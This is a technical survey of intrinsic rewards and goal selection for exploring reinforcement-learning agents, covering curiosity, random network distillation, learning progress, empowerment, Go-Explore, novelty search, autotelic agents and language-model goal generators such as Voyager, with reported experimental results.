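The function $\phi$ turns the next picture into a shorter list of numbers, so the model doesn't have to predict every pixel. An agent that has never built a house of ice is bad at predicting whether one will melt, so it earns a reward for building one. After it has built a few, its predictions are accurate and the reward is close to zero.

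Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, without rewarding them for playing well or signalling when a game had ended. In about 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of $\phi$, the agents scored higher than one that acted at random. In *Super Mario Bros.* an agent reached 11 levels. The agents mostly avoided dying, although nothing penalised death, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers suggest that scores rose because game designers place new sights along the route to success. In some games novelty and success don't coincide, and there the curious agent did worse than the random one.

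The reward has a flaw when the world contains real randomness. Imagine a screen that shows the result of a fair coin flip at each step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent predicts $p$, its expected squared error is

$$0.5\,(1-p)^2 + 0.5\,p^2 = 0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2$$

Even the best prediction, 0.5, leaves an error of 0.25, which no amount of experience reduces. The agent can therefore still earn 0.25 per step by watching the screen when the rest of the neighbourhood has become predictable and earns it nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever is worth 25. Suppose the agent could earn 1 per step for 50 steps, four times the screen's rate, in an unexplored valley 200 steps away. The valley's present value is about 5.3, but the agent would give up about 23 by leaving the screen for those 250 steps, so it stays.

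Burda and colleagues tested whether this problem, known as the noisy-TV problem, occurs in practice. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only that reward never found the room, while agents that also had the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the room consistently. The television was a strong distraction, but some agents could overcome it, at least when they also had an extrinsic reward to find. An agent that has already used up its extrinsic reward has no such goal to draw it away from the television.

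Researchers had known of the problem since Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). A common remedy was to choose a $\phi$ that keeps only what the agent can affect, so that the agent earns no reward for watching leaves move in the wind. This failed with the television in the maze because the agent had the remote control and could affect what was on the screen.

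An agent whose model is too simple, or that sees too little of its surroundings, also makes errors that never go away, so its reward can trap it in the same way even if the world isn't random.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. The method, RND for short, uses two neural networks. The researchers fill the target network $f$ with random numbers and never change it. The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to copy the target's output for each picture $x$ that the agent sees, and the reward is its error:

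$$r^i = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same picture. If the screen shows only heads and tails, the predictor soon learns the target's output for both pictures, and the reward falls to zero even though the agent can't predict the next flip. Pictures unlike any the agent has seen still produce large errors, so the reward works as a measure of novelty.

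With RND the agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the average human score is 4,753. When Burda and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for its error in predicting the next picture, it averaged 400. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent standing at a doorway couldn't tell whether its next step would carry it through. This randomness acted as an unplanned noisy TV, and the agent kept going back and forth between two rooms.

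The RND reward also disappears over time. Agents trained without any points from the game collected keys and opened doors because these led to new sights, and one run found 21 rooms. Their scores rose and then fell, since an agent has no reason to pick up a key once it has done so many times.

With both rewards switched on, the agent often settled into playing with dangerous things once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent had seen fewer dangerous positions because they are hard to reach and easy to die in, so the predictor still made errors there. The behaviour fits an agent collecting what was left of a fading reward.

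RND is less robust than its design suggests. A screen that shows a fresh random photograph every time supplies pictures the predictor has never seen, and the errors persist until it learns to copy the target for photographs in general. A reward can resist a television that flips among a few fixed images and still trap an agent in front of one that runs through an endless series of new ones, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out. RND's high scores also owe something to the rest of the agent. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gave several bonuses the same underlying learning algorithm and found that the older pseudo-count matched the newer ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*, reaching 5,000 points. (The comparison used RND's bonus without some of the other techniques that had helped the original agent.)

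### Rewarding what the agent learns

Surprise is a poor guide when there is nothing to learn from it, so other rewards measure learning itself. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If $q(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before the observation and $p(h)$ is its probability afterwards, the reward is

$$r^i = \sum_h p(h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

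Suppose a lever in the dragon's cave always opens the same door, and the agent thinks that door is equally likely to be the left or the right one. The first pull shows the agent which door it is and earns $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. The second earns nothing. If the agent instead knows that the lever opens a random door each time, no pull earns anything. For the same reason, an agent that knows the noisy TV is random gets no reward for watching it.

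Information gain shrinks faster than a count bonus. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for the kind of model they used, it is at most $1/\hat N$. A picture with a pseudo-count of 100 therefore gets a reward of at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 from the square-root formula. They conclude that agents rewarded for information gain explore too little for the strongest theoretical guarantees. Information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must track a probability for every hypothesis it considers.

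Learning progress is a cheaper substitute. It compares the error $e_n$ that the agent makes now with its error after one more piece of experience:

$$r^i = e_n - e_{n+1}$$

An agent learning whether different blocks melt might have errors of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 in successive attempts. Its rewards are then 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For the coin-flip screen they are $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ every time, apart from chance fluctuations. The agent leaves the screen because it isn't getting any better at predicting it, and it leaves the blocks for the same reason once it understands them. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an early demonstration, the Playground Experiment of Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, in which a robot chose whichever physical experiments most improved its predictions. (An agent can also use learning progress to choose which goals to practise.)

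*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared rewarding surprise with rewarding progress in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same 200-pixel picture. In the other half, each visit produced 200 new coin flips, so the prediction error there can't fall below $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps, an agent with Schmidhuber's original reward, for prediction error, still had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, about the same as the lowest possible error on the random ones. An agent with his later reward, for reducing the error, got down to 2.94.

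Learning progress was long hard to use with large neural networks, since the agent has to know how well an older version of itself would have predicted each step. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, added a second network $g$ that estimates what the error was before the last update. Their reward is

$$r^i = g(s, a) - \log(\text{current error})$$

where $g$ predicts the logarithm of the older error. If the error has halved, the reward is about 0.69, and if it hasn't changed, the reward is 0. In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, the reward for a predictable change and the reward for a random one both reached zero after about 150 steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious*, which estimates the randomness and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and rewarded the random change more in the meantime.

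In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, Hou and colleagues' agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise in the maze, it came slightly behind an older method. On another task, driving a car up a hill, it covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds without noise, compared with 91% for the best rival. With noise added, it covered 67% and that rival 61%, while RND fell from 46% to 28%. Learning progress therefore protects against randomness but isn't the best guide in every environment.

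### Empowerment

Empowerment is a reward for having influence. It measures how much the agent's next $n$ actions can determine what it observes afterwards:

$$r^i = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\ o_n)$$

Here $o_n$ is the observation after the last action, and $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A player in an open field who can step in four directions can produce four outcomes, so empowerment over one step is 2 bits. At the bottom of a sealed pit, every action leads to the same place, so empowerment is 0. A television that changes channel at random also gives 0, but one that lets the agent choose among eight channels gives 3 bits.

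Empowerment doesn't depend on how often the agent has visited a place. The field is worth 2 bits on the first visit and on the millionth, so the reward doesn't run out as the world becomes familiar. For the same reason, it rewards going somewhere new only if the new place offers more influence. After the dragon, an agent with this reward could find the spot with the most options and stay there.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares these rewards in one small imaginary world. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes, inspecting or playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then switches off. If it plays, the display stays on, showing digits that follow its button presses and colours that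 change at random. The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, and it can hear the alarm in both modes. An agent that wants to know its world should inspect, because playing teaches it nothing about the machine that it would not learn by inspecting.

An agent rewarded for prediction error does best by playing, because the random colours keep surprising it. An agent rewarded for empowerment also does best by playing, because the buttons control the digit. Even a count bonus favours playing if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, because the display keeps showing a wider range of symbols. Information gain favours inspecting, provided later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

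With no discounting, information gain stops distinguishing between the modes. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and whichever mode it chooses, its expected gains over an infinite future add up to exactly 2 bits. A reward for reducing uncertainty must therefore run out if the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses is finite. The rewards that continue forever do so because of chance or control, and the agent can keep receiving them without learning anything.

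One can try to make the reward last longer by basing it on how far the agent's beliefs move, but this can favor learning less. Suppose the agent can either learn four yes-or-no facts at once or learn three of them one by one and never learn the fourth. If all 16 combinations of answers start out equally likely and the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875, while learning only three in stages earns 3. Viteri and colleagues' results concern the best possible policy under each reward, which an agent in training may not find.

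### Losing the way back

An agent can also run short of reward while most of the world is still unexplored. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe intrinsic reward as "nearly always a consumable resource" and give the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze would still earn plenty of reward, but the agent has already used up the reward along the path there. Its neural network has probably also forgotten the way, because training on new experience tends to overwrite old skills. The researchers call this problem "detachment".

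A related failure, "derailment", affects agents that do know the way. Most learning agents take some random actions to discover new things. If reaching a fortress takes 100 steps and any wrong step ruins the attempt, an agent whose random actions make 5% of its steps wrong arrives in only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of attempts.

Go-Explore addresses both failures by keeping a list of places and how to reach them. It repeats four steps:

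1. Choose a place from the list, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the list, and replace an old route if the agent has found a better one.

To keep the list manageable, the program treats similar pictures as one place. The first version shrank each picture to 11 × 8 grey pixels, so two pictures of the same room with the character in almost the same position usually counted as one place.

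In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet and colleagues report that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules. On *Pitfall*, where earlier agents had scored nothing, Go-Explore averaged 6,954. They compared it more directly with an agent given a count bonus in a task where a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves. The agent with the count bonus used the same definition of a place but never got the object onto any of them, even with 50 times as much experience.

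These results depended on the program returning to a place by loading a saved state of the simulator, as a player reloads a saved game. A second phase of training then turned the routes into a policy that could cope with chance events. A robot in a real kitchen can't reload, but the researchers also built a version that walks back using a goal-conditioned policy. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later isolated the value of the third step by comparing agents of this type with and without it. After 200,000 training steps in a world of four rooms, the agent without it had barely entered the last room, while the agent that took some random actions after each arrival had covered three rooms thoroughly and was well into the fourth.

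A list of places stops an agent from forgetting where novelty is, but it doesn't create more novelty. When its designers specified which details of *Pitfall* mattered, Go-Explore found all 255 rooms. After that, it would still pick rooms to explore from, because every place keeps some chance of being picked, but it would find no new rooms to add to the list.

More recent work applies the same idea to language models. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) has a model write initial answers to a reasoning problem, finds the points where the model was least certain of the next word, and starts new attempts from there. The partial answers up to those points serve as the stored places. The exploration serves an assigned problem, so the method helps the model reach a goal but doesn't give it a motive to continue afterward.

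### Abandoning the exit

Two of the researchers behind Go-Explore, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier tested what happens if an agent has no reward for its goal at all. In novelty search, a program creates many slightly different controllers for a robot, runs each one, and uses the most unusual as parents for the next generation. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours so far:

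$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, y_i)$$

The maze experiments in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) defined a robot's behaviour as the point where its run ended. If the three nearest earlier endpoints are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the robot's novelty is the average distance, 3. Novelty falls towards zero when other robots have already stopped at almost the same point.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with rewarding robots for ending close to the exit. Their hard maze had dead ends that came near the exit, while the real route first led away from it. Robots rewarded for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 for robots rewarded for novelty. Novelty worked better because once many robots had stopped in a dead end, stopping there was no longer new.

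Novelty search succeeded largely because the maze was enclosed, so a robot that kept ending up somewhere new had to reach the exit eventually. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score as novel by driving off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. The experiment shows that a direct measure of progress toward a goal can be a bad guide to reaching it, but not that novelty will lead to any particular goal in a world as large as Minecraft.

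### How long an exploration reward can last

Whether a reward runs out depends on what the designer counts as new. Minecraft's map has about $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ columns of blocks inside its outer barrier. An agent with a count bonus for each column could enter a new one every second for over 100 million years and earn the full reward each time. It would do best to keep walking over new ground, even if every plain looked like the last one. If the count bonus were for each kind of landscape instead, the reward would start to fade after the agent had seen each kind, such as plains, deserts and forests, a few times.

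Learning progress would also fade long before the map ended, because an agent that predicts one plain well can usually predict the next. But it can come back. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues saw their agent's intrinsic reward decay as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jump at around 20 million steps, when it entered a region it had never seen. The reward had faded while the game still had novelty beyond the agent's reach. In the dragon game, an agent's reward might likewise fade on the plains and return when it first enters the Nether. But to get there, the agent must build a portal frame out of obsidian and light it, and a reward that has already faded for everything it knows probably won't help it much.

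## How an agent chooses which of its own goals to practise

An autotelic agent has a set of goals, each with its own test of success, and when an attempt at one goal ends, it picks another. The set might include "kill the dragon", "stand on the highest mountain" and "build a bridge over the river". The agent therefore doesn't depend on a single reward that fades as the world becomes familiar. How well this works depends largely on the rule for picking goals, because a large world offers far more of them than an agent has time to practise, and many are trivial or impossible.

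### The loop

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out a general scheme for such agents. In outline, and close to the version that Colas and colleagues give for reinforcement learning, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps a set of goals. Each goal has a description and an achievement function, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour fulfils the goal.
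2. It observes its situation and samples one goal from the set.
3. It acts for a while with its goal-conditioned policy, aiming at that goal.
4. It applies the achievement function to what happened. For the mountain, the function might return 1 if the agent came within two blocks of the summit and 0 otherwise.
5. It updates the policy, its record of how well it does at each goal and, in some designs, the set of goals itself.
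6. It goes back to step 2.

The simplest autotelic agents start with goals and achievement functions that a programmer wrote, and learn only how to reach the goals and which one to pick. More advanced agents also learn to represent goals and to recognise success.

An autotelic agent has the achievement functions, not only the rewards they produce, so it can score any attempt against any goal, including goals it wasn't pursuing. Forestier and colleagues make it a principle of their scheme that what the agent finds out while trying for one goal should help it with the others.

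### Turning failures into successes

Suppose the agent sets out for a fortress in the Nether, takes a wrong turn and ends up beside a lake of lava. It never reached the fortress, so every step earned 0, and an ordinary learning algorithm can learn almost nothing from the attempt. But the same steps did lead to the lake. In hindsight relabelling, the agent changes the goal in its record of the attempt from "be at the fortress" to "be at the lake" and recalculates the rewards, so that the last step now earns 1.

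The effect is easiest to see in an agent that keeps a table of values. Let $Q(s, a, g)$ be its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow Q(s,a,g) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) - Q(s,a,g)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If all the estimates start at 0, replaying the failed trip with the fortress as its goal changes nothing, but replaying it with the lake as its goal raises the estimate for the last action to 0.1. A second replay raises the estimate for the action before that to $0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.1$, or about 0.01, and further replays raise the estimates for earlier actions. In their grid worlds, Yang and colleagues treated half the states in each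 attempt as if they had been the goal, so one failed attempt could provide dozens of successful examples.

Relabelling only teaches the agent about goals it happened to reach. An agent that has never left the grasslands gets plenty of practice at reaching places there, but none at reaching a fortress elsewhere.

### Picking the goal that is improving

An agent could pick its goals at random, but it would waste most of its time if most goals were impossible. It could prefer goals at which it succeeds about half the time, as some designs do. But if a goal depends on a coin flip, the agent will succeed half the time forever and never get better. Learning progress avoids both problems. For a goal $g$, it is the change in the agent's probability of success:

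$$LP(g) = P_{\text{now}}(g) - P_{\text{earlier}}(g)$$

To decide whether to practise a goal, the agent needs to know how much progress it would make by practising that goal next. It can't observe this, so it assumes that its recent progress on the goal will continue.

In two of their three test worlds, Forestier and colleagues turned progress into choices with a simple rule. In 20% of cases the agent picks at random, and in the other 80% it picks in proportion to progress. With $n$ options, the probability of picking option $k$ is

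$$p_k = \frac{0.2}{n} + 0.8\,\frac{LP_k}{\sum_j LP_j}$$

In this example, an agent has three goals. Its success rate has recently risen from 40% to 70% at building a bridge and from 98% to 99% at making a table, and it has never managed to push a cloud. The table below shows how often the agent picks each goal now, after it has mastered building a bridge, and after it has also stopped improving at making a table.

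| Goal | Progress now | Picked now | Bridge mastered | No progress anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bridge | 0.30 | 84% | 7% | 33% |
| Make a table | 0.01 | 9% | 87% | 33% |
| Push a cloud | 0 | 7% | 7% | 33% |

The rule ignores goals on which the agent's success rate isn't changing, whether it always succeeds, as with the table, or always fails, as with the cloud. It divides practice time by each goal's share of the total improvement, however small that total is. Once the agent has mastered the bridge, it spends 87% of its time on the last percentage point of table-making because nothing else is improving.

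When progress is 0 on every goal, the formula divides by zero and the program has to pick at random. This is a useful sign that the agent has nothing left to learn from its current goals, but it can be wrong, because progress is also 0 on a goal the agent could learn later with skills it doesn't have yet, just as it is for the cloud. The 20% of choices made at random are there partly to catch such goals when they come within reach.

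### Sticks, a mine cart and a robot arm

Forestier and colleagues tested this kind of selection in three worlds where the agent could reach some objects only by using others as tools. In the first, a simulated arm could pick up a stick with a magnet on the end and use it to drag a toy that was out of reach. In the second, a Minecraft agent had ten seconds per attempt to avoid water holes, pick up a pickaxe, break through diamond blocks and push a cart along a track. In the third, a real humanoid robot moved two joysticks with its arm. One joystick steered a toy robot, which could knock a ball around an arena and so set off lights and sounds. All three worlds also contained objects the agent couldn't affect, such as a simulated cat and dog that wandered at random.

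The agent had a separate group of goals for each object. For the stick, these were all the places where it could end up. The agent chose an object based on learning progress, then picked a random goal for that object. It tried a slightly altered version of the stored movement whose result had come closest to the goal. It altered only the part of the movement from the moment the object first moved, so that it would still grasp the stick before trying something new with it. By the end of training, agents aiming to move the stick did so in 95% of attempts, compared with 7% when the alterations could affect the whole movement.

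The researchers compared agents that chose objects by learning progress with agents that chose them at random, agents that practised with only one hard object (the toy, the cart or the ball), and agents that followed an order the researchers designed by hand. The table gives the median results. Percentages are the share of possible positions to which the agent moved an object.

| | One hard object | Random choice | Learning progress | Hand-designed order |
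|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick | 0% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Pickaxe | 7% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Cart (different results) | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Robot's right joystick | 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| Robot's ball | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The clearest result is that agents with only one hard object to practise with did badly. Those that practised only with the cart never moved it. An agent acting at random found the pickaxe in 0.04% of attempts and broke a block in 0.00025%. An agent practising movement around the arena found the pickaxe about 10% of the time. Practising with the pickaxe led it to break a block about 1% of the time, and practising on the blocks led it to the cart about 8% of the time. Because practising easier goals can lead an agent to harder ones, a designer who cares only about the dragon may do better to let the agent practise mining and bridge-building too.

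The evidence for learning progress is weaker. It beat random choice on most objects, but only slightly for the robot's ball. The cart results varied widely between runs, and when the researchers asked trained agents to push the cart to particular positions, the advantage over random choice could have been chance ($p = 0.09$). When they removed the ten uncontrollable objects from the simulated arm's world, random choice did about as well as learning progress. Much of the benefit there came from not wasting attempts on those objects, eight of which never moved.

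### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

The agent has to estimate the progress term in the formula from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it compares its success rate over its last 20 attempts at a goal with its rate over the 20 before. If its true success rate stays at 50%, the two rates will still differ by about 0.13 on average by chance. That is more than the 0.10 by which the agent may really be improving at another goal. With 500 attempts in each group, the average difference falls to about 0.025, but few agents can make 1,000 attempts at each goal.

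Forestier and colleagues handled this by estimating progress for a whole object at a time, which works when goals fall into obvious groups. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to work out for itself which goals belong together. In their text-only test world, Little-Zoo, the agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a particular collection of objects, and "grow lion" is impossible if the collection includes no water.

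The agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, enough for 20 attempts at each goal. About 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent that picked goals at random would try to grow a carnivore once in a thousand attempts on average.

The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learned from its successes and failures. MAGELLAN adds a second copy of the same model that reads a goal and predicts the agent's probability of success. It learns from recent results and keeps older versions of itself, so the program can compare two predictions:

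$$LP(g) = \bigl|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\,\bigr|$$

If the model's current version gives "grow lion" a 35% chance of success and the older version gave it 10%, the estimated progress is 0.25. Progress can be estimated even if the agent has never attempted that goal. The model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so a success with one carnivore also raises its prediction for others.

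Averaged over eight runs, the agent with MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. The only other method that mastered all four categories learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it used groups that the researchers had defined by hand, including one that contained all the impossible goals. On goals the agent hadn't practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups and 0.53 for separate tracking, which had to assume a success rate of 0 for anything new. On new carnivore goals, MAGELLAN's error was much larger than its average, at 0.30.

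A set of goals can look exhausted when the agent still has more to learn. In a further test, one agent had mastered grasping and growing plants after 50,000 attempts but had not yet learned to grow animals, and its measured progress was 0 on every goal. Gaven and colleagues then replaced all its goals with new ones of the same kinds. With no measured progress to use, MAGELLAN had no advantage over tracking goals separately, and the hand-made groups led to new progress sooner. A random choice among the five groups picks herbivores one time in five, compared with seven times in a thousand for a random choice among individual goals. When the goals were replaced later in training, while the agent was improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the hand-made groups.

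These experiments used one small model in a world without chance events, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from them to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Staying a while after arriving

In the methods described so far, the agent picks a new goal as soon as it finishes an attempt. This can be a mistake, because an agent that has just reached a fortress for the first time will leave without exploring it if its next goal is back at its base. Go-Explore avoids this by having the agent explore from the place it has reached. Yang and colleagues, who compared agents with and without this step, call it "post-exploration".

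In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, the agent has no goal during post-exploration. It takes random actions for a set number of steps and earns no reward. Afterwards, the program adds any new places to the set of goals and relabels those steps, so the agent also starts learning how to get there. Yang and colleagues measured success by testing whether the trained agents could reach every position in the world, and they counted the extra steps against the agents that took them. Post-exploration still helped in all three grid worlds and in two tasks with continuous movement, a robot arm and a U-shaped maze. In the two continuous tasks, it made little difference at the start of training, when the agent rarely reached its goals, or at the end, when it had nowhere new to find.

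*When to Go, and When to Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested whether post-exploration, in which an agent explores further after reaching a goal, is still useful when the agent heads for its next goal without first returning to the start. In a world of four rooms, post-exploration still helped, though less than when agents returned to the start. The researchers' explanation for the benefit is that the route to the next goal usually takes the agent back through places it already knows.

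They also varied how often the agent stayed to explore. If it had visited a goal $n$ times, it stayed with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the agent always stays. With $\beta = 0.05$ it stays 79% of the time at a place it has visited 100 times, and it did slightly better than when it always stayed. With $\beta = 1$ it stays there only 1% of the time, and it did clearly worse. Exploring for longer after a longer journey also helped, since a distant place takes longer to get back to.

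Random actions work in a small grid, where any step may lead through a door. They would help much less in a fortress where an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to discover anything. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that a humanoid robot will never stand up by moving its joints at random.

### Skills that fade

An agent that stops practising a goal may forget how to reach it. If its success rate at making tables drops from 95% to 60%, its learning progress is −0.35. In their robot experiment, Forestier and colleagues gave no weight to objects with zero or negative progress. Under a similar rule, the agent would practise making tables only when it chose that goal at random, even though it now needs more practice.

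MAGELLAN uses the size of the change in success rate and ignores its direction, so a drop of 0.35 attracts as much practice as a gain of 0.35. This makes noise a bigger problem. Lucky and unlucky streaks tend to cancel out when an agent averages gains and losses over time, but they add up when it counts both as progress, so a goal that depends on luck can seem to show progress indefinitely. Ignoring direction also helps only while a skill is fading. Once the success rate has stayed at 0 for a while, the old and new estimates are the same, and the agent can't use them to distinguish a forgotten skill, such as making a table, from an impossible goal, such as pushing a cloud.

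Forestier and colleagues' agents largely avoided forgetting because they stored every movement they tried and never overwrote one. The drawback, according to the researchers, is that a set of stored movements generalises less well than a single trained network. The agents coped with the varied starting situations in these experiments, but the researchers expect them to do worse when only a few of the goals are reachable from each start.

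### A goal set that someone else drew up

All these agents choose goals from types that a designer fixed beforehand. The simulated arm could practise with a stick because the researchers had given it a system that recognised and tracked sticks, and had defined a separate group of goals for each object. When they combined all the objects into one group, a single goal might require moving one toy left and another right at the same time. Agents practising randomly chosen goals from this group moved the magnetic stick to only 11% of its possible positions and never moved the toy.

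The way the designer describes goals also affects how soon the agent runs out of goals it can improve at. In the simulated arm's world, a goal for the hand was usually just a final position, and the agent's progress with its hand faded as it turned to other objects. The robot's goals specified the hand's whole path, and there are so many possible paths that the robot went on improving at them for a very long time. However, the extra goals were all just different arm movements.

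Yang and colleagues add every place the agent sees to its set of goals, but they add no other kind of goal. In the dragon game, such an agent might learn to stand on any block in the world, including ice, without ever having the goal of building a house out of ice.

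## How an agent invents goals it was not given

An agent that invents its own goals, such as building a house out of ice, needs a generator to propose them. It also needs a test of success for each goal, because otherwise it can't learn from its attempts. Finally, it needs a filter, because most of the goals it could generate are impossible or pointless. In recent work, researchers have often used language models for these jobs, because the models have learned from huge amounts of text about what people do.

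Teodorescu and Yuan give two reasons for writing goals in words. First, a sentence can leave out things the agent doesn't control. An agent can achieve "Go to the garden" in any weather, but if its goal is to match a photograph of the garden on a sunny day, it can't succeed when it rains. Second, words can be recombined, so an agent that has goals about houses and goals about ice can form a goal about a house of ice.

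### Naming what the agent has already done

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, put an agent called LMA3 in a text-only kitchen with seven ingredients and four tools. The agent starts without any goals and acts at random. A version of ChatGPT then does three jobs:

1. After each episode of 25 actions, it reads a record of what the agent did and describes up to ten goals that the agent happened to achieve, with the step at which it achieved each one. This is hindsight relabelling in the model's own words.
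2. From the 4,000th episode, it also proposes goals. It reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has reached, and returns a harder goal made up of two to four of them. "Rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard", for instance, breaks down into picking up each item and putting each one away.
3. It judges which of these goals the agent really achieved, including the ones it described in the first step.

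The agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved each goal. To pursue a harder goal, it plays the stored sequences one after another, which works because the kitchen is exactly the same every time.

In 10,000 episodes the agent collected about 9,000 goal descriptions, including "waste food" and one about putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. That count overstates the variety because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals. Most of the variety came from relabelling. Letting the model propose goals added only a little, and nearly all of its more complex proposals were recipes. Replacing the 11 simple examples in the relabelling prompt with 11 more elaborate ones increased variety much more than the proposals did.

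Colas and colleagues also wrote their own list of 69 things a person might want done in this kitchen. When they searched the agents' stored sequences after training, they found ones that achieved about 98% of the list. The figure was the same for agents whose model never proposed a goal. Much of what looks like invention here is therefore the model naming something the agent has already done by chance.

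The test of success was the weak point. The researchers compared the model's judgments with human labels for 100 episodes and found that it passed 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. These errors matter most for hard goals. If the agent achieves a goal in 5 of 100 attempts, the model recognises about 4.6 of them but also passes about 8.6 of the 95 failures, so about two-thirds of the successes it reports are false. A false success can also do lasting damage. The agent keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short failed sequence that the model passed could replace a longer one that works.

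### Voyager and the next task in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces a language-model agent for Minecraft (a language model that runs in a loop so that it can act over many steps). Before each task, GPT-4 receives the agent's situation: what it carries and wears, nearby blocks and creatures, the type of landscape, the time of day, and its health, hunger and position. GPT-4 also receives lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed, and uses all this to propose one new task. For example, an agent in a desert might be told to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

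GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, runs it in the game, reads any error messages and tries again. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the result. If the program passes, the agent saves it in a library so that later programs can use it. If it still fails after four rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may come back to this one later.

The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with tasks in a random order, the number of items fell by 93%, because the agent kept attempting tasks it wasn't equipped for. A hand-designed order also did worse than GPT-4's. Removing the check on success cut the number of items by 73%.

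GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game. The check for whether a task was complete also sometimes failed to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

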